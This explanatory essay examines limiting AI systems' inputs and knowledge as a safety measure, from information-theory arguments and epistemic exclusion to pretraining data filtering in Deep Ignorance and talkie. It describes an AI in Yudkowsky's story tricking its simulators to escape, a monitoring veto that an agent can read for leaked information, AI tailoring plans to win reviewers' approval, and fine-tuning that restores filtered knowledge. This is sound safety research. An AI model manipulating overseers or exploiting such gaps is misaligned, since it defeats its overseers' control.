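John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concluded that observing N bits can let a system steer outcomes by more than N additional bits, contrary to his earlier conjecture. In his counterexample, a channel delivers a million-bit message only if the sender includes a random 50-bit password. A sender who has seen the password can deliver all million bits, while one who has to guess succeeds on average once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, and so delivers about a billionth of a bit per attempt.

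This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Suppose the password protects a memory of a million random bits, which a controller wants to overwrite. In one possible starting state, the password is already certain, so even a blind controller can set every bit. The theorem therefore allows a controller that has observed the password to reduce entropy by up to 1,000,050 bits. This bound is correct, but it gives no assurance that the password will protect the memory.

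Shovelain and McKernon reply that the password is valuable only because it lets the system gather or unlock more information, which a boxed system could not do. They argue that, at any given moment, the password's usefulness is limited by the information in it plus what the system already knew.

The point about following up applies to a password that opens an archive, since the designer can keep the archive out of reach. It fails for Wentworth's channel because the sender submits the password and the million-bit message together and reads nothing afterward. The other point covers this case, because a sender with nothing to write gains little from a large channel, but it protects the designer only if the system starts with little knowledge.

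Large language models have a great deal of knowledge before they observe anything about their situation. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 trillion bits. If only a thousandth of that were usable knowledge about the world, it would still be 1.6 billion bits. A few observed bits can determine which part of this knowledge applies. Suppose a model working in a hospital sees an error message that reveals which of 1,000 database products the hospital uses. The message supplies about 10 bits, and it makes everything the model has read about that product's security flaws relevant. Similarly, picking out one catalyst from 4,096 candidates takes 12 bits, and someone who already knows industrial chemistry may need only the catalyst's name to complete a working process.

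Shovelain and McKernon include training data among the things to restrict. Developers can reduce it, for instance by training only on old text, but a model that knew little enough to satisfy the inequality would be unsuited to most of the work people want models to do.

Limiting data protects a fact much better when prior knowledge doesn't help a system infer it. If someone chooses a 50-bit password by tossing coins, a model trained on the whole internet faces the same 2⁵⁰ possibilities as an untrained model. But a model trained on medical texts can infer a diagnosis from one line of a prescription record.

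### Three frames of a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is about how much an extremely intelligent observer could infer from very little data. In the story, a future humanity with an average IQ of 140 sees stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second. The pattern stops after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half, and another batch arrives ten years later. Scientists work out that the bits are pictures of a world with five spatial dimensions and deduce much of its physics. They come to believe that their own universe is a simulation run by rather dim creatures in that world. Over a very long time, they learn enough about the creatures to trick them into providing internet access, and then escape. For the creatures, three days pass between their first words to humanity and the end of the story.

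Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his senses efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. He adds that it might think of general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

He does accept a limit: nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that hypotheses with a total probability of p predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 1 arrives with probability p and eliminates 1 − p of the total, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is

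p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is never more than one half. If p is 0.9, the bit usually eliminates 10% and occasionally 90%, for an average of 18%.

This limit is very loose for images. An uncompressed frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. If a theory of gravity could be written as a computer program of 10,000 bits, one frame would contain over 700 times the bits needed to single out that program from all others of the same length. Counting bits therefore can't refute Yudkowsky, but his claim also requires the bits in the picture to depend on which theory is true.

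titotal, a blogger with a PhD in computational physics, argues that they hardly do. Under Newton's theory, two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a meter apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds with no other forces, each would move about 1.3 nanometers. (titotal gives a tenth of a nanometer because of an arithmetic slip, which makes no difference to the argument.) If each webcam pixel covers a millimeter, that is roughly a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times the attraction.

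More footage would not necessarily help, because wind is not purely random. The air flowing around two apples might push them slightly together, so averaging over many videos could leave an error that looks just like gravity. titotal argues that nobody would accidentally film the kind of experiment needed to measure the attraction between objects. When Henry Cavendish measured this attraction in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out drafts.

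The webcam shows apples accelerating downward, but they could do that because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the observer must assume an object outside the picture that is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. General relativity is even harder to detect. Astronomers tested it during an eclipse by measuring how much the sun bends passing starlight, which is less than a thousandth of a degree. titotal also reveals that the apple and grass pictures in his article are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so such pictures can evidently exist without the law that the observer is supposed to infer from them.

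titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would give Newton's theory a high probability and general relativity a decent one. Against that claim his argument is very strong. Yudkowsky's actual wording requires only that general relativity be among the hypotheses under consideration, and a mind that had explored enough geometry might well list it. Being on the list has some value, because 20 bits of good evidence can make a one-in-a-million hypothesis about as likely as not. But titotal is right that the apple would supply hardly any of those bits, and an observer cannot do much with a theory that it has no reason to prefer to its rivals.

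Neither argument is about a system like today's language models. A trained model has learned physics from the work of Newton and Einstein, so it does not need to derive gravity from a picture of an apple. The picture only has to show that the scene is on Earth. Facts that designers want to hide from such a model are often easier to infer in the same way, because the model has already learned the possible answers and needs only enough data to choose between them.

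### From implied to inferred

As with ciphers, a system may have all the data it needs but lack the computing power to use it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes this point about learning in general. For example, a map fully determines the shortest route through a list of cities, but finding that route may take enormous computation. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips to compare.

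The author argues that discovering gravity must also take a series of steps, each building on earlier ones, and that a system can skip a step only if it already has the knowledge that step would provide. On this view, a superintelligence that knows nothing about the world is impossible, because intelligence consists largely of stored, reusable patterns. This is plausible, but the author doesn't estimate how many steps discovering gravity would take and concedes that the number might be small.

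Designers should also be careful about treating a large search as a barrier. In 2006, mathematicians found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points, using software that rules out most routes without examining them. The article's estimate that finding the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe assumes that every route is checked.

A language model does much of the slow work of finding patterns during training, so it can apply them in one pass when it receives a prompt. Some of these patterns carry over to unfamiliar material. According to the article, GPT-2, a language model, could identify images reasonably well with little modification. The argument from computation is therefore a good reason to doubt that a blank system could learn physics from three frames, but a much weaker reason to expect a trained model to miss what a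 record implies.

### Chaos and old data

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some predictions would be impossible even for a system with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of physics, because chaotic systems magnify small uncertainties exponentially. Their standard example is the weather. After about 10 days, detailed forecasts become worse than guesses based on the local historical climate.

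Better instruments extend forecasts surprisingly little. If errors double every two days, making the initial measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Making them a million times more accurate extends it by about 40 days. Quantum mechanics also rules out perfect measurements, so there will always be some error that grows.

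Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They consider the question open, since neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. Even if they are right, this unpredictability would be a weak defense. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they know which months are wet, and a manipulator could likewise rely on what usually persuades people. In a conversation, the manipulator also sees each reply before choosing its next sentence, so it rarely has to predict far ahead.

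Touchette and Lloyd's work shows how much difference such updates make. They consider a chaotic system that a controller can influence only by small adjustments. If uncertainty about the system's state doubles at every step, the controller, however intelligent, must obtain at least one new bit per step to keep the state within a fixed range. This minimum is low, since a single typed sentence carries dozens of bits.

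A designer could instead delay the data. Shovelain and McKernon mention a proposal to let a system act only on information that is at least 24 hours old, which would make it worse at fast tasks such as exploiting the stock market. If uncertainty about a chaotic system doubles every hour, a day's delay removes 24 bits of information, which is all the information in a measurement accurate to one part in 16 million. The delay removes no information about facts that stay the same from one day to the next, such as a chemical formula or a patient's chronic illness.

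## Forbidding a system to model particular subjects

Limiting an AI system's data cannot hide facts that the system can work out by reasoning. For example, a system needs no outside evidence to find out that 333 is not a prime number, because it can do the division. Facts about people are harder to deduce, but a system with a few pages of its operator's writing and enormous computing power could test many theories about the operator and keep the ones that fit. A designer who relies on input boxing may therefore also have to restrict what the system thinks about. The aim is a system that is generally capable but ignorant of one subject, usually people or its own operators.

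In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title phrase for any restriction that keeps an AI from modeling some part of reality, or allows it only a crude model. He asks how to build an AI that predicts everything very well except the contents of your basement. If the basement contained a large freezer, it would raise the electricity bill, hum through the floor and explain why you bought so much beef at once. Training favors tracking hidden causes, so a system that has to predict all this would probably develop an internal quantity that is high when there is a freezer downstairs, even if its designers deleted everything labeled "basement".

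Yudkowsky's other example is a mathematician who never learns whether 333 is prime. This mathematician couldn't add up the number's digits, because they total 9, and any number whose digits total 9 is divisible by 9. The mathematician also couldn't multiply 3 by 111. Yudkowsky allows that a practical exclusion could be much less strict. For instance, designers who want to prevent manipulation might accept an AI that predicts people badly and everything else somewhat less well.

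### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* proposes an AI that understands physical objects and technology but may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. "Behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads.

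An AI forbidden to model human minds would find it hard to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to commit what Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of beings inside a computation, since a detailed enough simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer. If the ban also covered the AI's own mind, the AI would find it harder to improve itself.

An AI system could be designed to detect when a problem is about to require a model of a mind, and switch to an approved model. The system would have to recognize every attempt to model a human, including through things humans have partly influenced, such as traffic, prices or the layout of a kitchen. Alien civilizations would be easier to exclude, because no aliens are visible and ignoring them shouldn't spoil the system's other predictions.

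Alternatively, developers could build a system that uses a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself, and design it to be bad at modeling people. Human monitors might have to approve each new subject before the system could study it. But Arbital warns that the system might try to set up a new domain for modeling humans once per second. Reviewing those 86,400 daily requests at five minutes each would take 900 people working eight-hour shifts.

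A simpler proposal, STEM AI, would leave people out from the beginning by training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use interpretability tools to check that the model represents nothing else. Even a system limited to problems like protein folding could be extremely valuable. However, it could still produce another model that represents other subjects, so developers would have to check everything it builds. It also couldn't help make later AI systems safe for people, because that work requires reasoning about people. STEM AI might therefore speed up AI development without improving anyone's ability to control AI.

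Most of these designs depend on recognizing thoughts about people. *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (TsviBT, 2022) explains why this may be hard. An AI making plans that involve a coffee cup may use a concept much like its overseers' own, which they could look for, but it may also have a different concept that serves some of the same purposes, as the unlabeled quantity does for the freezer in the basement.

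### Measuring what thinking adds

Instead of searching for concepts, a designer could look at what the results of a calculation reveal. Ordinary information theory does not help here, because it treats everything that follows from an observer's knowledge as already known. *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty* (TsviBT, 2016) proposes a measure called logical information, which is how much a good predictor's estimate of one calculation's result changes when the predictor learns the result of another. The predictor has limited computing time, so it can be unsure what a program will output even when it has the whole program.

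This can give a different answer from mutual information. In the earlier example of two coins, seeing one coin gave no information about whether they matched. If the coins are replaced with two long, difficult calculations that each produce 0 or 1, a predictor that learns one result can spend all its time on the other calculation. TsviBT suggests that its estimated probability that the results match might then go from 50% to 80%. That removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty, although the mutual information is zero.

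To keep an agent from modeling its operator, a designer could have the predictor screen the agent's calculations. Let H be the operator's response to some plan, and let K be the list of results that the agent already has. The agent proposes a calculation X. The predictor estimates H from K alone, then estimates it again with X's result, x, included. It vetoes the calculation if

uncertainty(H given K) − uncertainty(H given K and X = x) > limit.

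Otherwise, the agent may run the calculation and add the result to K.

The case for this scheme is that the predictor is at least as good at inference as the agent. If the agent could use K to predict the operator well enough to manipulate them, the predictor could make the same prediction with low uncertainty. So the operator should be safe as long as the predictor's uncertainty stays high. Meanwhile, the agent could do any amount of work on subjects that reveal nothing about the operator.

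TsviBT does not think the scheme works. Most of the reasons concern how information behaves, so better engineering would not remove them.

### Why the veto fails

A veto gives the agent information. If the predictor approves a calculation about steel and rejects one about sleep, the agent learns that sleep is related to how the operator will respond, even though K has not changed.

The veto can also reveal the result it was meant to withhold. Suppose a calculation has a 10% chance of producing a 1 and otherwise produces a 0. A 1 would raise the estimated chance that the operator approves a plan from 50% to 95%, while a 0 would lower it to 45%. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the predictor vetoes only a 1, so an agent that knows the rule can tell from a veto that the result was 1.

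To prevent this, the predictor could decide before the calculation runs, based on the average change it expects. Here the average is 0.08 bits, so it approves the calculation, but one time in ten the agent receives a result that produces a change of 0.71 bits. The predictor could instead reject every calculation with even one revealing outcome, but this would block much harmless work, and each rejection would still show that the calculation was relevant to the operator.

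Results that were harmless when the predictor approved them can become revealing later. For example, suppose the predictor gets an hour for each request, which isn't enough to infer anything about the operator from a table of how quickly they answer emails, so it lets the agent have the table. Months later, K is a hundred times as long, and the predictor needs a hundred hours just to read it. In that time, it might be able to infer a lot from the table, which the agent already has.

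If the predictor's computing time keeps growing, it will eventually be able to work out the operator's response. Its uncertainty will then be zero, so it will detect no leak in any calculation and approve them all. The same happens if it can predict the operator well from the start. The predictor has to be good enough to detect anything the agent could infer, but not so good that it can already predict the response. A designer could deliberately keep it weak, but then a stronger agent might draw conclusions that the predictor misses, so the argument for the scheme fails.

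The limit may also apply to the wrong quantity. Suppose the operator answers either "yes", with no explanation, or "no", with one of 1,024 equally likely explanations. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely, the total uncertainty is 6 bits. A calculation that raises the chance of "no" to 90% increases the total to about 9.5 bits, because the agent now expects an explanation but can't predict which one. The agent can predict much better whether the operator will agree, yet under the formula it has lost information.

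A workable limit would also have to cover both the agent's calculations and its observations. An agent can learn the result of a calculation without doing it, by watching a reliable computer display it. With enough data about how people behave, even a simple algorithm might find what persuades them, and an agent with very little data might work it out by thinking for longer.

The most fundamental problem is that anything useful to people is evidence about them. If operators would accept only one of 1,024 possible bridge designs, an agent that reliably finds it has obtained 10 bits of information about what they accept. If the designer had limited the agent to one yes-or-no clue, its chance of success could at most have doubled, from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. The operators could specify exactly what the bridge must do, so that the agent could test designs without considering anyone's approval,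 but the specification would also reveal something about them, such as how much they are willing to pay for safety.

Even without these problems, the scheme would need a predictor that assigns sensible probabilities to the results of almost any calculation. In a 2016 talk, Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discussed logical induction, then a new algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Its main guarantees hold only in the long run, but the scheme needs a reliable estimate each time the agent makes a request.

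### What ignorance of people would gain

Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (MIRI) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system knows little about people. Their example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Its developers test it on made-up cities, and its plans look good. The plans probably are good if the AI has no model of human judgment, but if it has learned what people approve of, they may look good because the AI tailored them to win approval.

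To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of the plans an AI might produce are good, and that all good plans look good to the reviewers. If 5% of bad plans also look good, a plan that passes review has a 69% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers, so that 60% of its bad plans look good, the chance falls to 16%. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but their approval is much weaker evidence in the second. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the mutual information between the AI's output and the reviewers' judgment has gone up, so the audit is less independent.

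Preventing a system from modeling its reviewers would reduce the risk that they approve flawed plans, but wouldn't remove it. When reviewers reject a flawed plan, developers adjust the system and try again, and over many rounds this favors systems whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that aims at approval every time it produces a plan.

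Kumar and Garrabrant also expect programming mistakes to be less disastrous if an AI knows little about people. An AI that accidentally pursues the opposite of its goal would probably do less harm if the goal was to solve puzzles than if it was to satisfy human preferences. An AI that never learned psychology would have more trouble exploiting its operators' mistakes, and one that contained no detailed record of what people value would be a less attractive target for someone making threats. They also list mind crime and the possibility that a system built to predict people will develop parts that pursue their own goals, though they think human models increase this last risk only slightly.

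### What it would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. Even if a system can prove theorems or arrange atoms precisely, people still have to work out how to use those abilities to make the future better. They must turn vague wishes into exact tasks without help from an AI that understands what people mean, and exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to do many jobs, and even puzzles contain traces of the people who designed them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether to model people, because human models are worth having only if they are very good.

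Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was much more skeptical in a comment on the Arbital article. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that they would gain much, since an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must already have something deeply wrong with it. This second objection is weaker than the first, because Kumar and Garrabrant already assume in their argument about mistakes that something may be wrong with the system. Its ignorance could still limit the damage while developers look for the fault.

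Garrabrant later gave a different main reason for forbidding an AI to model people, in a conversation with DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He thought overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thoughts about people than to sort the good ones from the bad.

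Shah replied that people can make AI safer by supervising how it reasons, and that a system learns about people from their supervision. He first argued that how much it learns depends mainly on its task, but later in the conversation he accepted that feedback on a system's reasoning contains much more information about people than feedback on its results. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people (a number he admitted to making up) but would make little difference for a marketing system.

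He still considered human supervision more than a hundred times as likely to work. A STEM system somewhat smarter than people might be fairly safe, he said, because it couldn't plan a successful betrayal without understanding them. But a far more intelligent system with goals of its own could want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control those resources, and it might learn very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that ignorance could not be a permanent solution, but he wanted researchers to pursue it because its risks differed from those of supervision. He wasn't satisfied with either approach.

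Their examples of systems that manage without human models were narrow, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and programs that learn the board game Go by playing against themselves. Shah thought an AI could learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it could discover it from scratch. Developers have largely taken the easier route, as Christiano's first objection would suggest. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the same model may prove a theorem for one user and advise another on a divorce. Such a model can no longer be made ignorant of people, but its developers can still try to keep it from learning a much narrower subject, such as how to make a particular toxin, by leaving that subject out of the training data.

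## Leaving facts out of the training data

Data filtering removes documents or passages before training, so a developer who finds a mistake in the filter may have to retrain the whole model. Even so, developers of biological models already rely on this method. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins.

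### How a filter works

The developer first has to define the subject to leave out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24,453 scientific papers connected to WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

The researchers next screened the documents with a text search, which takes little compute. To build the list of search terms, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, and the researchers cut these down to 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" and "viral evolution", but also "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the total, went into the training data without further screening.

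A classifier, in this case a small language model, can then estimate how likely each flagged document is to be about the forbidden subject. The researchers were concerned that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would miss the same content in other kinds of documents, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They discarded a document if any part of it scored above about 1%. Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword list had flagged.

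Finally, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, so a filtered model could not do worse merely because it had less training data. They then tested the models on the biology the filter was meant to remove, on ordinary school and college biology, and on unrelated subjects.

### What a 2% miss rate leaves behind

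The main training collection contained 409,935,485 documents, and the most lenient filter removed 0.94% of them. Suppose that this is the true share of documents on the forbidden subject, which would be about 3.85 million. In tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of such documents, so the number it misses is

409,935,485 × 0.0094 × 0.02 ≈ 77,000.

A second stage adds to the number of documents missed by the first. If the classifier wrongly clears 5% of the forbidden documents that reach it, the total number of forbidden documents left in the data is 3.85 million × (1 − 0.98 × 0.95), or about 266,000.

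The harm done by a filter's misses depends on how many documents state each fact. If the filter misses each document independently with a probability of 2%, a fact stated in only one document has a 2% chance of staying in the training data. That chance rises to 64% for a fact stated in 50 documents and 98% for one stated in 200. But real misses cluster. For example, a filter that uses a list of scientific terms could miss every post on a forum whose members use nicknames for pathogens.

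The 98% figure is probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues measured it on scientific papers, rewritten versions of those papers, and web pages that the keyword list had already flagged, so their test could not measure how often the list misses a web page.

Stricter filtering also discards more unrelated documents. The keyword list alone removes 8.42% of the collection, or 34.5 million documents. If only 3.85 million of these are on the forbidden subject, about nine out of ten discarded documents are unrelated to it.

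### What the filtered models knew

WMDP-Bio had to be changed before it could reliably measure whether a model lacks dangerous biology knowledge. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, and three language models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also made a version in which the model never sees the four options together, and they check which option it assigns the highest probability.

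| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Forbidden biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 25% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 25% |

Filtering removed the model's entire advantage over guessing when the options were hidden, but more than half of the advantage remained when they were shown. Some of what remained may come from tricks for multiple-choice tests, and some from knowledge of legitimate biology. To check whether the filtered model was just less used to the format, the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model nearly 100,000 practice documents. Both improved by about two points, so the gap stayed.

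In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) report a smaller effect on a broader target, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy did not drop significantly on tests of harmless science, mathematics, code or prose. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was only 8.7 points without the filter. The result is therefore little evidence of how well filtering would work on a model that knew the subject well.

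Their comparison of classifiers suggests that a filter's accuracy on sample documents may not predict how well it limits what a model learns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, sorted the sample documents best but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. The researchers therefore scanned everything with a much smaller model and, in one version, added Sonnet as a second check. The model trained on the resulting data answered harmful questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because the sample documents, which were written by AI, differed too much from real ones.

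### Removing words instead of documents

An article about a hydroponic farm may contain one sentence about *E. coli*. A document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens in the training data. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. In one method, called masking, the model reads medical tokens as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never sees the original.

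They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the placeholder method produced a model that predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

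Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats it as unknown whether larger models need more extensive filtering. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive threshold can compensate, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well.

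The filtered models could still recognize medical text, despite having learned little about medicine. A simple classifier using their internal representations could distinguish medical tokens from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. After training to refuse medical questions, models made with the placeholder method refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more harmless questions. Rathi and Radford think the models were distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar text. This is useful to a developer who wants refusals, but it also means that filtering may hide a subject's contents from a model without hiding that something is missing.

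### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the forbidden papers, in 10,000 rounds of adjustment. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred rounds, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards the researchers tested for comparison. One of those was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden biology.

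The attack still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for the original training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that finding good material to train on is the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. This obstacle would not stop a well-funded group that already has the expertise.

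Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Restoring medical knowledge to their largest model took 13 times as much fine-tuning text after the placeholder method as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) combined filtering with repeated adjustments during training that made the model worse at the unwanted material. To match an unfiltered model, a billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as one trained with filtering alone.

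However, slow relearning does not prove that more knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to make a model relearn more slowly without leaving out more data or changing what it computes.

Filtering offers almost no protection if the user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forbidden papers. The filtered models could still read and reason about biology, so they did well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and access to the abstract. The researchers also tried teaching models falsehoods by adding altered papers full of errors to the training data, but the models often did better on the forbidden questions, perhaps because the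 papers familiarized them with the vocabulary.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution for downloadable models. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers is in a better position because it can give a version with access to a database of the missing material to trusted users but not to others. Its protection then depends on controlling what the model can access during use.

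### A library that ends in 1930

Developers can also leave out all text written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. Later history is convenient for testing such a restriction because it contains thousands of well-known facts that the model should not have.

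The team screened each document with a classifier that looked for short sequences of words that did not belong to the period, but this did not keep out all later facts. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed three of his laws. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

A shrewd observer in 1930 might have guessed that Roosevelt, then governor of New York, would become president, but could not have guessed the title of the Agricultural Adjustment Act. But talkie dated that law and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, two years too late, which suggests that it had learned about them from scattered fragments of text rather than a proper history of the period.

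These scraps are easy to miss. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's output described a second world war as unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked. Averages can also hide leaks. Levine and colleagues measured the probability talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events, and it was lower on average for events after 1930. That pattern would hardly have changed if a few hundred of the later events had leaked into the training data.

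Later facts can get into such a model in several ways:

- **Wrong dates.** A library catalog may list a modern book as an old one.
- **Later additions.** A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, or footnotes by a modern editor.
- **Transcription.** Old books have to be converted from scans into text. Modern AI systems make fewer mistakes than older software, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts.
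- **Training as an assistant.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored talkie's answers, and another Claude model held practice conversations with it. An earlier version of talkie came out of this process speaking in listicles.

Facts could still leak through the last route even if every document were genuine, because each score carries a little information from a judge trained on text about the 21st century.

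Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with a model of 7.24 billion weights. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and made a new set of tokens from the old texts. They then trained the model as an assistant on example answers restricted to words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of common function words. They still consider it difficult to eliminate every leak. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

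Restricting the whole collection also reduces a model's performance much more than removing one subject does. Talkie did worse on standard tests than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and poor transcription may explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

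Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger successor, with better detection of leaks, in summer 2026. That October, *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a similar model for classical Chinese, still cited the 1930 version of talkie.

### Leaked or inferred

If a filtered model produces a forbidden fact, either the training data still contained that fact (leakage) or the model deduced it from other information in the data (inference). Talkie's output about the New Deal is almost certainly the result of leakage, because the names and details are too specific to deduce.

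Levine and colleagues showed talkie several short programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its training cutoff, and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded at a few very simple ones. Given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Talkie got the language from the prompt and had apparently learned enough about inverse operations from old books to write the decoder.

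The evidence from image generators is less clear. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time, and it rules out errors in the safety filter as the cause. With 10% unsafe images in training, the rate was about 26%. A model that has learned to draw people, knives and blood from harmless pictures may be able to draw a stabbing without having seen one. Further training on only safe images raised the first model's rate to 25.3%, an increase that is hard to attribute to unsafe content leaking in from the new images.

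*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows that after complete filtering, the mutual information between the removed documents and the model's weights is zero, provided that nothing else in training depends on those documents. The weights then hold no information about those particular documents, but they may still encode a good deal about the subject, because safe documents can teach some of the same skills.

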